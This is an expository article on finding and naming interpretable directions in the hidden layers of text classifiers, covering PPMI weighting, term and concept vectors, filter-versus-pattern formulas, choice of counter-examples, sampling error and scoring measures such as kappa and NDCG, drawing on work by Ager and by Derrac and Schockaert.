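# Naming Directions in the Hidden Layers of Text Classifiers, and What They Show About the Learned Task

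## Hidden layers as spaces in which words correspond to directions

A text classifier is a program that assigns documents to categories. It might sort posts by the discussion group they came from, or assign genres to a film based on its reviews. Many text classifiers are neural networks, which convert each document into several lists of numbers before giving an answer. Nobody chooses what these numbers stand for, because the network learns to produce them during training. Researchers can still learn something from them by treating each list as the coordinates of a point and looking for directions along which some property that people can name increases. In a network that has learned to recognise film genres, one direction might run from the least frightening films to the most frightening. Researchers can use such directions to find out what the network has learned about its task.

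### Documents as points

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed function, called the activation function, to the sum. The first layer takes in the document, the last gives a score for each category, and the layers in between are called hidden layers. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce the difference between the network's scores and the correct categories.

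For each document, the trained network computes one number at each unit. The numbers from a single hidden layer, taken in order, form the document's activation vector at that layer. If the layer has 100 units, this vector is a point in a 100-dimensional space. A collection of 14,000 films gives a different set of 14,000 points at each hidden layer.

The network needs numbers to start from as well. The simplest choice is a bag of words, which records how often each word occurs in a document and ignores word order. Raw counts have two defects: long documents get high values throughout, and words like "movie" get high values in every film's reviews. A weight called positive pointwise mutual information (PPMI) corrects for both, by comparing how often a word occurs in a document with how often chance alone would put it there:

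$$\mathrm{ppmi}(d,w)=\max\left(0,\ \log\frac{P(w,d)}{P(w)\,P(d)}\right)$$

Here $P(w,d)$ is the share of all words in the collection that are occurrences of word $w$ in document $d$. $P(w)$ is the share that are occurrences of $w$ in any document, and $P(d)$ is the share that are in $d$. Suppose the collection has a million words, 1,000 of them are "scary", and 10,000 are in one film's reviews. We would expect ten occurrences of "scary" in those reviews by chance. If there are fifty, the ratio is 5 and the weight is log 5, or about 1.6. A word that occurs no more often than expected by chance gets a weight of zero.

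PPMI vectors are easy to read because each entry corresponds to a word, but they are very long and mostly zeros. A terrifying film gets a zero for "scary" if none of its reviewers used the word. Document embeddings reduce this problem by representing documents as much shorter vectors, often of 50 to 200 numbers, with similar documents close together. One way to make them is multidimensional scaling, which starts from a table of how dissimilar each pair of documents is and places the documents as points so that the distances between them match the table as closely as possible. However, the individual coordinates usually lose their meaning, so no single number represents "scary".

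A classifier can take document vectors as its input. This input embedding exists before the classifier is trained, so it can be compared with the hidden layers. If "scary" films are already separate from other films in the input embedding, finding them separate in a hidden layer is little evidence of what training added.

### From a word to a direction

To find a direction for "scary", one first divides the films into those whose reviews contain the word and those whose reviews do not. A linear classifier then looks for the flat boundary that best separates the two groups. In two dimensions the boundary is a line, in three it is a plane, and in more it is a hyperplane. It consists of all points $x$ that satisfy

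$$v\cdot x+b=0$$

where the dot product $v\cdot x$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, and $b$ is a constant that shifts the boundary. The vector $v$ is perpendicular to the boundary and points towards the side with the "scary" films. There are several ways to fit it, and they do not all give the same direction.

The dot product also gives a ranking. The further a film lies from the boundary on the "scary" side, the larger its $v\cdot x$; the further it lies on the other side, the smaller. The constant $b$ is the same for every film and cannot change their order. Take a space of only two dimensions, with invented positions for four real films, and let $v=(0.6,\ 0.8)$ and $b=-1$:

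| Film | Position $x$ | $v\cdot x$ |
|---|---|---|
| *The Blair Witch Project* | (3, 2) | 1.8 + 1.6 = 3.4 |
| *Alien* | (3, 1) | 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6 |
| *The Godfather* | (1, −1) | 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 |
| *Shrek 2* | (−2, −1) | −1.2 − 0.8 = −2.0 |

The boundary is where $v\cdot x$ equals 1, so the first two films fall on the "scary" side. Neither coordinate alone measures fright. *The Blair Witch Project* and *Alien* share a first coordinate, but $v\cdot x$ separates them because it combines both coordinates.

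A ranking like this can differ a good deal from a ranking by word counts. Ager (2021), in *Disentangling Low-Dimensional Vector Space Representations of Text Documents*, a doctoral thesis from Cardiff University, gives the example of a reviewer who finds it scary how much money goes into advertising a film. The film's reviews contain "scary", but its point may well lie among films that frighten nobody, in which case it ranks low. A film whose reviewers all wrote "creepy" instead can rank high for "scary" because it lies near other horror films.

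A feature direction orders documents by a nameable property. A term direction, the kind used here, comes from separating documents that contain a given word from those that don't. Using a term direction to rank documents assumes that those most strongly related to the word lie furthest from the boundary, as Ager expects. This is plausible, but the linear classifier receives only yes-or-no labels, and nothing in its training requires the most frightening film to lie furthest out. A direction can separate two groups well and still order the films within each group badly, so the separation and the ranking need separate checks.

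### Where the method came from

The idea of meaning as geometry comes from cognitive science. Philosopher Peter Gärdenfors's theory of conceptual spaces (2000) represents a thing as a point whose coordinates are its qualities. *A Thorough Formalization of Conceptual Spaces* (2017) lists temperature, weight, pitch and hue among its examples of dimensions. Dimensions that belong together form a domain, such as colour, which consists of hue, saturation and brightness. Points that are closer together represent things that are more similar.

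In this theory, properties are regions, and Gärdenfors proposes that the natural ones are convex. *From Conceptual Spaces to Quantum Concepts* (2024) explains that this means anything between two instances of a concept is also an instance. For example, if two shades are red, so is every shade on the line between them. Gärdenfors supports the proposal with experiments on how people divide the space of colours, and with the argument that convex regions are easy to learn.

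Gärdenfors's dimensions have meanings from the start, but the axes of a space built from text mean nothing in particular. In *Characterising Semantic Relatedness using Interpretable Directions in Conceptual Spaces* (2014), Joaquín Derrac and Steven Schockaert, two computer scientists at Cardiff, used such a space to try to automate a kind of everyday reasoning. For example, the British film board gave *Die Hard* an 18 rating, and *Drive* is more violent than *Die Hard*, so *Drive* must have an 18 rating as well. A program can draw this conclusion only if it has the information that *Drive* is more violent, and people rarely write such comparisons down. Derrac and Schockaert proposed to derive them from the space instead.

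They gathered reviews of the 50,000 films with the most votes on IMDB, kept the 15,000 films with the most text and used multidimensional scaling to place them in 100 dimensions. They measured the dissimilarity of two films by the angle between their PPMI vectors. For each of 22,903 words and phrases, they fitted a hyperplane and took the vector perpendicular to it as the term's direction. To describe how two films differ, they drew the vector from one to the other and looked for the term directions most nearly parallel to it. When they compared *The Blair Witch Project* with *The Godfather*, the best adjectives were "spooky", "scary" and "scarier" for the first and "italian", "corrupt" and "immoral" for the second.

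Most terms did much worse than these. Derrac and Schockaert scored each hyperplane with Cohen's kappa, which measures how well predictions agree with the truth, corrected for chance. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. About half the terms (11,837) reached 0.1 and only 379 reached 0.5, so many words don't correspond to clear directions in this space.

The quality of the directions also depends on the collection. *Inducing semantic relations from conceptual spaces* (Derrac and Schockaert, 2015) extended the work to types of place, using the tags on photographs, and to wines, using tasting notes. The film directions again made sense, with one group of terms around "scary" including "shivers", "chills" and "creeps". The wine directions were poorer, and none exactly captured tannin, acidity or heaviness of body, which are among the first things a wine drinker would compare.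 Derrac and Schockaert point out that they had only 330 wine varieties, and less text about each one.

It is debatable how much of Gärdenfors's theory this approach keeps. His theory groups dimensions into domains and measures distance differently within a domain and across domains, while Derrac and Schockaert use one undivided space. They use points as a coarse approximation of regions, because learning the regions' boundaries would take far too much data. Their directions also need not be at right angles, so there can be more directions than dimensions. The theory gives a reason to look for meaningful directions, but its psychological evidence does not carry over to a space computed from film reviews, so the directions have to be justified by the results.

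Derrac and Schockaert insisted on multidimensional scaling because they did not expect directions to be meaningful in the spaces that some other common techniques produce. Ager, whose thesis Schockaert supervised, tried several other embeddings and found that the method works more widely than they had expected. The thesis then applies the same procedure to the hidden layers of trained networks, using activation vectors as the points.

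This is a real extension because multidimensional scaling is designed to make distance reflect dissimilarity, while training a classifier rewards only arrangements that help predict the categories. A hidden layer could in principle scramble every property that the categories do not require. Ager trained two classifiers that can be used to examine this. NNET-U starts from an input embedding and has one hidden layer of the same size, so one can compare the space before and after that layer. NNET-B passes PPMI-weighted word counts through a layer of 1,000 units and then one of 100, which supplies the activation vectors.

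Ager found nameable directions in both, though they depended partly on how the networks were built. ReLU, the usual activation function for such networks, turns every negative number into zero, and it did not give good directions in early tests. Ager switched to tanh, which keeps negative values.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Researchers studying large language models have a similar idea, which they call the "linear representation hypothesis". According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) popularized the phrase in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They propose that networks represent features of the input as directions in the space of activation vectors, and that an activation vector is a sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. In a small example from McCoy, Soulos and colleagues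 (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, "dogs" has the vector [2.0, −0.3], "jump" has [0.6, 1.8], and "dogs jump" has their sum, [2.6, 1.5]. One reason to expect this arrangement is that each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so if a property lies along a direction, a unit in the next layer can detect it in a single step.

The idea that directions represent concepts remains a hypothesis, and researchers do not agree on how to state it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) distinguishes a weaker version, in which a direction can effectively represent a concept, from a strong version, in which directions are the best representation for all concepts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) considers a version of the strong claim, in which every feature is a neat and independent direction, "almost certainly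 false" for today's main type of language model, but accepts that directions approximate many features well. Some features are not linear at all. Ranking films by how frightening they are does not require the strong version, only that one property increases roughly steadily along one direction in one layer, which researchers can check case by case.

### Encoded, rightly named, used

Suppose someone trains a network to recognise film genres and finds a direction for "scary" in its hidden layer. Concluding from this that the network classifies horror films by how scary they are would conflate three separate questions.

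One question is whether the layer encodes the property, meaning that the property can be read from the layer's activations. The usual evidence is separability, or how well a linear classifier can use those activations to tell documents with the property from those without it. This is the easiest of the three questions to answer, and finding term directions answers it with little extra work.

Another question is whether the name is right. The label is a word, which may have more than one meaning. Ager notes that "serial" might refer to a series of films or to a serial killer. Even a word with one clear meaning can mislead. The direction for "scary" might really order films by how much their reviews resemble reviews of horror films. A horror comedy would then rank high and a frightening documentary low, although the two readings would agree on most other films. Looking at the films at the top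 of the ranking helps, but films on which the two readings disagree are more informative.

A good separability score doesn't show that the classifier uses a property, in the sense that changing it in the layer changes the output. *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats it as well established that reading a property from a layer shows only that the information is available there. Information can pass through a network just because nothing in training removed it. In Ager's NNET-U for films, some of the clearest directions belonged to "listinfo" and "mailing", leftovers from mailing lists that have no obvious connection with genre. The network may ignore them, or they may mark reviews from a certain period and so help a little with genres that were popular then, but their separability would be the same either way.

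To find out, one has to intervene. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes a 2021 approach in which researchers remove a property from the activation vectors and measure how the network's behaviour changes. Researchers can also amplify a direction instead of removing a property. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) recounts how researchers found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet and amplified it to ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge.

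A successful intervention shows that the network uses a direction, but not that the direction's name is correct. Moving films along the "scary" direction may raise the network's score for horror, but the score would also rise if the direction stood for resemblance to horror reviews.

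## Fitting a direction to a word or concept

Two researchers looking for a "scary" direction in the same network can find different ones if they choose different layers, label the films differently, use different counter-examples or calculate the vector with a different formula. Some of these choices shift the direction by a few degrees, while others change the property it represents.

### Preparing the documents

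The first step is to choose a layer. Ager had few to choose from because both classifiers in the thesis are shallow. In deeper networks, researchers usually expect simple properties in the early layers and abstract ones nearer the output. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) gives colours and edges as examples of simple properties in image classifiers. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) also works with images and usually uses a late layer, but Delzer and Bender note that earlier layers may represent some concepts better.

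*Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) recommends fitting the direction at several layers, which is safer than relying on one. The resulting vectors share a label but may not have the same effect on the network. The paper calls two vectors consistent if adding one at the earlier layer has exactly the same effect as adding the other at the later layer, for every input. Activation functions make this hard. With tanh, raising a unit's input from 0 to 1 raises its output by 0.76, but raising it from 2 to 3 adds only 0.03. Adding the same vector for every film at one layer therefore shifts the next layer differently for each film, and no single vector can match all those shifts.

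A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, produces a vector for every token (a word or piece of a word) at every layer, so one also has to choose which vector stands for the document. Some classifiers base their answer on a single final-layer vector, such as the one for a special marker at the start of the text. That vector is the natural choice, because no other vector in that layer affects the answer. In models that process text from left to right, only the last token's vector can reflect the whole text. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, use this position, just before the model answers.

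Another option is to average over all the tokens, but then one frightening sentence in a long review contributes little. Taking the maximum of each coordinate across the tokens preserves high values that occur in only one sentence. Delzer and Bender choose between the average and the maximum by experiment when they combine the regions of an image.

Averaging has another drawback when the labels come from words. If a review contains "scary", that token's vector is part of the average, so a linear classifier may succeed by detecting the word rather than anything about the film. NNET-B has a similar problem because its input contains a separate PPMI weight for each word. One check is to delete the word from the input, recompute the activation vectors and measure how much separability remains.

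The next step is to set a minimum frequency, because a word that occurs in only five documents gives five positive examples, too few to locate a direction in 100 dimensions. For the hidden layers, Ager considered only the 10,000 most frequent words. Earlier experiments on input embeddings used cut-offs of 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000. A strict cut-off reduces coverage, since words for narrow subjects are often rare.

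Each document gets the label 1 if it contains the word and 0 if not. This is reasonable for a short post in a discussion group, but each film document combines all the reviews of one film, and "scary" is likely to occur somewhere in a large set of reviews. The label therefore depends partly on how much people have written about the film. If the layer encodes popularity, many term directions may partly point towards it. Comparing films with similar amounts of text would reduce this problem.

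Most words are absent from most documents. If 140 of 14,000 films contain a word, a classifier that always answers "no" is right 99% of the time. Ager's remedy is to give each positive example the weight

$$\frac{n}{2y}$$

where $n$ is the number of documents and $y$ is the number that contain the word. Here the weight is 14,000/280, or 50. With a corresponding weight of about 0.5 for each of the other films, both groups have a total weight of 7,000. The weights mainly move the boundary. If the two groups form bell-shaped clouds with the same spread, and there is enough data, the weights change only the constant $b$ and leave the ranking as it was. Real groups seldom fit that description, so the direction can change too.

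The boundary also needs a test on documents not used to fit it, especially in spaces with many dimensions. In 100 dimensions, a hyperplane can separate 101 points under any labelling, even a random one, unless the points line up in some special way. The same is true of 769 documents in a layer of 768 numbers, the size used in the standard version of the language model BERT. For the classification tasks, Ager used two-thirds of the documents for training and one-third for testing, and set aside a fifth of the training documents to choose settings. The same split suits term directions.

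The last step is to take the perpendicular vector $v$, whose entries are the classifier's weights for the coordinates. Dividing $v$ by its length makes scores for different words easier to compare and leaves the rankings unchanged. Ager got similar results with two standard linear classifiers, logistic regression and a linear support vector machine.

### Three formulas

The vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is one of three common choices for the direction. Let $\mu_1$ be the average activation vector of the documents with the word, and $\mu_0$ the average of those without it.

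The classifier's vector depends on how the coordinates vary together within each group. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ records this: it lists the variance of each coordinate and the covariance of each pair. Logistic regression and support vector machines find their vectors by numerical search, but an older method, linear discriminant analysis, has a formula:

$$v_{\text{classifier}}=\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_0)$$

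The simplest alternative ignores $\Sigma$ and goes straight from one average to the other:

$$v_{\text{means}}=\mu_1-\mu_0$$

The third choice is the pattern vector. A classifier predicts the label from the coordinates, while a pattern predicts the coordinates from the label. For each coordinate, one fits a straight line with the label $t$ on the horizontal axis and takes its slope:

$$v_{\text{pattern}}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x,t)}{\mathrm{Var}(t)}$$

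If the labels are only 0 and 1, the line joins the two group averages and its slope is the difference between them. For 0/1 word labels, the pattern is therefore the difference of means, as Pahde and colleagues point out. The two can differ when the labels take more than two values, for example when $t$ is the word's PPMI weight in each document.

It is also possible to derive a pattern from a classifier that someone has already fitted. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give the formula

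$$a=\frac{\Sigma_x v}{\mathrm{Var}(v\cdot x)}$$

where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of all the documents together. Each entry of $a$ shows how one coordinate varies with the classifier's score. For linear discriminant analysis, $a$ points in the same direction as the difference of means. For classifiers with a penalty on large weights, or with a different measure of error, this need not hold exactly.

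### A worked example

Suppose a layer has two coordinates. Films with "scary" in their reviews average one unit higher than the others on the first coordinate and no higher on the second, so the difference of means is (1, 0). Within each group, both coordinates have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8. Linear discriminant analysis then gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0.8\\0.8&1\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}=\frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

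This vector is proportional to (1, −0.8), which is about 39 degrees from the difference of means.

The second coordinate has the same average in both groups, but it gets a large weight because it helps remove variation in the first that has nothing to do with "scary". Suppose both coordinates increase with the age of the film. A high first coordinate could then mean that a film is scary or that it is old. The second coordinate reflects only age, so subtracting 0.8 times its value from the first removes much of the effect of age. The gap between the group averages is still 1, but the variance within each group falls from 1 to 1 + 0.64 − 1.28 = 0.36.

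The table compares the two directions. The accuracies assume bell-shaped groups of equal size with the boundary halfway between them, and the last two rows give the scores for two invented films.

| | Difference of means (1, 0) | Discriminant (1, −0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between group averages | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation within a group | 1 | 0.6 |
| Accuracy | 69% | 80% |
| Score of an old film at (2, 2) | 2.0 | 0.4 |
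| Score of a recent film at (1, 0) | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The difference of means ranks the old film first because age has raised its first coordinate. The discriminant corrects for this and reverses the order.

### Detecting a property and describing it

Haufe and colleagues call the classifier's vector a filter. They wrote for brain researchers, who often assume that a sensor with a large weight picks up the activity they are studying. In one of their examples, only the first of two sensors responds to the experimental condition, yet the best possible classifier gives the second sensor twice as much weight. The second sensor's weight improves detection by helping to cancel noise, but it doesn't show that the sensor responds to the condition.

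In hidden layers too, a filter suits deciding whether a document has a property, or ranking films by it. A pattern is better for describing how the layer represents the property, or for changing it. Adding the filter (1, −0.8) to a film's vector raises the first coordinate but also lowers the second, which in the example makes the film more recent. Adding the pattern (1, 0) reproduces the average difference between the groups and leaves the second coordinate unchanged.

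Pahde and colleagues tested this on image classifiers by adding timestamps to pictures of skin lesions, brightening X-rays of hands and swapping body parts on computer-generated birds. Pairs of images with and without each concept gave them its true direction. At all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, on all three sets of images, patterns lay closer to the true direction than a support vector machine's vectors did, though those vectors were better at separating images with the concept from images without it. The test favours patterns somewhat, since it defines the true direction by how activations change when the concept is added, but this is the relevant standard for anyone who wants to change a representation.

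Patterns also have a weakness, because they include everything that differs on average between the two groups. If scary films are also more violent, the difference of means points partly towards violence. Haufe and colleagues warn that most methods, including classifiers, cannot fully separate properties that occur together.

Bertolazzi and colleagues asked language models whether logical arguments were valid and, separately, whether statements were true, and calculated a difference-of-means vector for each judgement. In two Qwen models, the cosine similarity between the two vectors averaged between 0.53 and 0.64 (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). The cosine similarity between the validity and harmlessness vectors was slightly negative.

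Some of this overlap may come from the labels. Bertolazzi and colleagues grouped the arguments by the model's answers rather than the correct ones, and the models tended to classify an argument as valid when its conclusion was true. But the overlap remained when the models reasoned step by step, which removed most of that bias, so the labels probably don't explain all of the overlap.

The angle between a filter and a pattern also depends on easily overlooked settings, such as the penalty that many classifiers place on large weights. In ridge regression, one such classifier, the penalty in effect adds a constant $\lambda$ to the variance of each coordinate. In the example this makes the direction proportional to $(1+\lambda,\ -0.8)$, which is 39 degrees from the difference of means without a penalty, 22 degrees with $\lambda=1$ and 5 degrees with $\lambda=9$. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues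 (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, derive the general result that ridge regression gives nearly the same direction as the difference of means when the groups are of equal size and the penalty is large enough.

The angle also depends on the units of the coordinates. If the first coordinate is multiplied by 10, the difference of means still lies along the first axis, but the discriminant becomes proportional to (0.1, −0.8). The angle between them rises to 83 degrees, although the films and the accuracy are the same. Pahde and colleagues found that rescaling the coordinates before fitting brought filters closer to the true direction, but never as close as patterns.

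This may be why researchers disagree about how much the formula matters. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2026) reports that different methods gave very similar vectors, while Pahde and colleagues found clear differences. Calculating both vectors for the layer being studied and measuring the angle between them takes little extra work. The choice hardly matters if the angle is small, but if it is large, the vector used to rank the documents should not also be used to change them.

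### Word labels and hand-picked examples

A collection of reviews supplies thousands of word labels without anyone having to read a review. An analyst can also choose the examples by hand. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced this approach under the name "concept activation vectors". For the concept "striped", an analyst might gather photographs of striped objects and a set of random photographs. The rest of the procedure is the same as for a word and produces a concept vector.

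Hand-picking examples lets researchers study properties that no single word identifies, such as dry humour or an unreliable narrator. It also avoids treating a review that calls a film "not scary at all" as a positive example, as labelling by the word "scary" would. However, hand-picked samples are small. Wenkmann and Garreau note that a typical concept in Broden, a widely used image collection, has about 50 examples.

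Random errors in word labels shorten the vector but do not change its direction, and a larger sample can make up for the weaker signal. Suppose 30% of the films labelled "scary" frighten nobody, and 10% of the other films are frightening. The difference between the two labelled groups is then 1 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.6 times the true difference. Systematic errors are worse because they change the direction. If the mislabelled films are mostly those with many reviews, the vector tilts towards popularity, and collecting more films of the same kind will not correct it.

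Hand-picked examples can have systematic errors too. For their tests on film reviews, Wenkmann and Garreau defined concepts by lists of positive, negative and neutral adjectives. If the counter-examples are ordinary reviews, the vector may partly separate word lists from prose, because the two differ in length and grammar as well as in tone. Short passages from real reviews would match the counter-examples more closely.

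### The choice of counter-examples

A direction depends as much on the documents without the property as on those with it. Suppose the first coordinate of a space measures resemblance to horror reviews and the second measures fright. Scary films average (3, 2), all other films average (0, 0), and horror films that are not scary average (3, 0.5). The difference of means between the scary films and all other films is (3, 2), which points more towards horror than fright. The difference between the scary films and the horror films that are not scary is (0, 1.5), which points towards fright alone. The two directions are 56 degrees apart, and an analyst could label either one "scary".

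Nicolson and colleagues found this problem in a skin cancer classifier, where changing the counter-examples substantially changed what a concept vector meant. Schnoor and colleagues manipulated a concept vector in an image classifier to raise or lower its sensitivity scores for chosen classes. These scores measure how the output responds to a small step along the vector. This is a worst case, since they worked directly on the activations and did not look for natural images that would have the same effect. Still, it shows how much freedom an analyst has when nothing fixes the choice of counter-examples.

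Delzer and Bender recommend taking the examples and counter-examples from the same class. They study image classifiers that rely on irrelevant features, such as a watermark that is more common in one class than in another. If the images with the watermark came mostly from one class, the vector would also include the other differences between the classes. For "scary", this would mean comparing horror films only with other horror films. That leaves fewer films, and it may be hard to find horror films whose reviews never use the word. The result would also describe only differences among horror films, and may not hold for comedies or documentaries.

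The original method also allows counter-examples with the opposite property. For example, comparing frightening films with comforting ones gives a direction that runs from comfort to fright. This direction is easy to interpret, but it may also reflect other differences between the two kinds of film, such as the age of the intended audience.

### Sample size and repeated fits

Even with a fixed rule for choosing documents, a different sample gives a somewhat different vector. For the difference of means, Schnoor and colleagues give the covariance of the vector over repeated samples:

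$$\mathrm{Cov}(v_{\text{means}})=\frac{\Sigma_1}{n_1}+\frac{\Sigma_0}{n_0}$$

where $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of documents with and without the property, and $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_0$ are the covariance matrices of the two groups. The smaller group usually contributes most of the error. If 100 of 14,000 films contain a word, the first term is about 140 times as large as the second when the groups have similar spread. Adding more films without the word would make almost no difference.

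Suppose a layer has 100 coordinates, each with variance 1 within the groups, and the true averages are 2 units apart. With 100 positive examples among 14,000 films, the expected squared error of the vector is about 100 × (1/100 + 1/13,900), or roughly 1. Nearly all of that error is at right angles to the true direction, so the vector is typically about 27 degrees off. With 1,000 positive examples, the angle falls to about 9 degrees. A minimum frequency that is adequate for a word whose groups lie far apart can therefore be too low for a word whose groups are closer together.

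Wenkmann and Garreau studied the other term in the formula. They kept the concept examples fixed and drew new random counter-examples for each fit. For the difference of means, logistic regression and support vector machines, they proved under stated conditions that the variance of the vector falls in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of counter-examples. They checked this with samples of 10 to 300 counter-examples, fitting 50 vectors at each size and repeating the procedure ten times. The rule held approximately for images, tables, text, and models that combine images with text. The text experiments used a BERT-based model and SmolLM2.

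For stable vectors, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend the difference of means with as many counter-examples as is practical. In their experiments on tabular data, this method gave the least variable vectors for a given amount of computing time. But sensitivity scores are often summarized by the share of a class's examples whose score is positive. For that share, extra counter-examples often stopped helping, and averaging over several fits worked better. They also warn that the necessary sample size depends on the layer and the network, so sample sizes from one study do not transfer directly to another.

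These experiments used the same concept examples throughout, so they do not show how much a vector would change with a different set. In the calculation above, almost all of the error comes from the choice of examples. To measure this error, an analyst can randomly split the documents into two halves, each with half of the documents that contain the word and half of those that don't, then fit a direction to each half and measure the angle between the two directions. Repeating this with new splits shows whether the first angle was typical. The angles will overstate the error of the final direction, because each half has fewer documents and both directions contain errors. If the angles remain large, the analyst needs more documents that contain the word, or can combine it with words of similar meaning.

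Larger samples and repeated fits reduce random error, but they cannot correct a poor choice of counter-examples. With enough data, comparing scary films with all other films gives a stable direction, and so does comparing them with other horror films, but the two directions differ. It is therefore worth fitting the direction at least twice, with different kinds of counter-examples. If the direction changes a lot, the label should include the comparison, for example "scary, compared with other horror films".

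## Deciding which directions count as features and naming them

Fitting a direction to every frequent word produces thousands of directions. Many correspond to no clear property, because the layer does not encode what the word refers to, and many others duplicate one another. In one of Ager's input embeddings for films, the 30 highest-scoring words included "hilarious", "laughs", "jokes", "comedies", "funniest", "funnier" and "gags". To get a usable set, researchers score the directions, drop the worst and merge those that point nearly the same way. They then need names that match what the remaining directions rank.

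### Scoring the separation

One can score a direction by how well its linear classifier predicts which documents contain the word. Accuracy, the share of documents the classifier gets right, is misleading for rare words, because a classifier that always answers "no" is 98% accurate if the word occurs in 2% of documents.

The F1 score ignores correct "no" answers. It combines precision, the share of "yes" answers that are right, with recall, the share of documents containing the word that the classifier finds:

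$$F_1=\frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

The formula for Cohen's kappa is

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the accuracy, and $p_e$ is the expected accuracy if the classifier kept its totals of "yes" and "no" answers but distributed them at random. For a classifier that always answers "no", both are 0.98 and kappa is 0.

The table shows the three measures for a collection of 14,000 documents. The "useful" classifier finds 80% of the documents that contain the word and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

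| Word occurs in | Classifier | Accuracy | F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of documents | Always "no" | 98% | 0 | 0 |
| 2% of documents | Useful | 95% | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| 50% of documents | Useful | 88% | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| 50% of documents | Always "yes" | 50% | 0.67 | 0 |

The useful classifier has the same error rates for both words, but its scores differ greatly. It correctly identifies 224 documents that contain the rare word but also wrongly flags 686 that don't, because so many documents lack the word. Accuracy is biased toward rare words, while F1 and kappa are biased toward common ones. A classifier that always outputs "yes" gets an F1 of 0.67 when half the documents contain the word. Its kappa is 0, but a kappa of 0.36 for a rare word may still reflect a better direction than 0.5 for a common one.

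### Scoring the ranking

None of these measures looks at the order of the documents on each side of the boundary. Ager therefore added normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a measure from research on search engines. It compares the direction's ranking with the word's PPMI weights and gives most importance to the top places. The standard form is

$$\mathrm{DCG}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{g(r_i)}{\log_2(i+1)},\qquad \mathrm{NDCG}=\frac{\mathrm{DCG}}{\mathrm{IDCG}}$$

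where $r_i$ is the word's PPMI weight in the document at position $i$, and IDCG is the DCG of the best possible order. The gain $g(r)$ is either $r$ itself or $2^{r}-1$, which makes high weights count for more. Both versions are in use, but DCG and IDCG must have the same gain.

Suppose a direction for "scary" ranks three films whose PPMI weights are 2, 0 and 1, in that order. With the linear gain, the DCG is 2 + 0 + 1/2 = 2.5. The best order gives 2.63, so the NDCG is 0.95. If the weights were in the order 0, 2, 1, the NDCG would fall to 0.67.

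The formula printed in the thesis uses the linear gain in the DCG and the exponential gain in the IDCG. With it, even the best order of the three films would score only 2.63/3.63, or 0.72. The maximum score also depends on the size of the weights. A word that occurs in a single document could score at most 0.43 if its weight there were 3, but 1.21 if its weight were 0.5. Rare words tend to have high PPMI weights, so the printed formula would put them at a disadvantage. The formula is probably a misprint, since Ager describes the IDCG as the best possible DCG, which is the standard definition. But if the software used the printed version, Ager may have selected somewhat different words than a correct NDCG would have.

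A more basic objection to NDCG is that it uses the PPMI weights as ground truth. A film whose reviewers all wrote "creepy" instead of "scary" has a weight of zero for "scary", so a direction that ranks it high gets a lower score, even though that ranking is useful. Ager reasons that if a ranking closely follows the weights, the word strongly influenced the space. That is plausible, but it means NDCG measures how well the space preserves the use of a word, and only indirectly how well it orders films by how scary they are.

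The measures agree on the clearest features. For films, all four gave high scores to "horror", "thriller" and "gore". Ager also listed words that only one measure selected. For accuracy these included "bags", "summers" and "woefully", which fits its bias towards rare words. For F1 they included "company", "street" and "road", which fits its bias towards common ones. The words unique to kappa included opinion words such as "flawless" and "garbage", but also "featurette" and "reviewed". The words unique to NDCG, such as "satire", "melodrama" and "depressing", look most like properties of films.

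Ager chose between the measures by using the selected features as input to a depth-3 decision tree, which applies at most three tests in a row, such as whether a film's "scary" score is above some threshold. NDCG was part of the best combination of measure and embedding in four of five collections, and kappa in the fifth, the types of place. This is a sensible way to choose a measure for predicting categories, but it favours words related to those categories, some of which may merely restate them. That is a drawback when the aim is to learn what a layer encodes.

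No particular score separates features from non-features. Ager kept the best 1,000 or 2,000 words, while Derrac and Schockaert required a kappa of 0.5 for the main features. To find out what a word of a given frequency can score by chance, one can shuffle the labels among the documents, refit the classifier and score it on held-out documents.

### Grouping similar directions

Derrac and Schockaert merge directions in four steps:

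1. Take the word with the highest kappa as the first seed.
2. For every other word with a kappa of at least 0.5, find its highest cosine similarity to any seed chosen so far. Make the word for which this value is lowest the next seed.
3. Repeat until there are twice as many seeds as dimensions, or 200 seeds in a 100-dimensional space.
4. Assign every word with a kappa of at least 0.1 to the most similar seed, and average the directions in each group.

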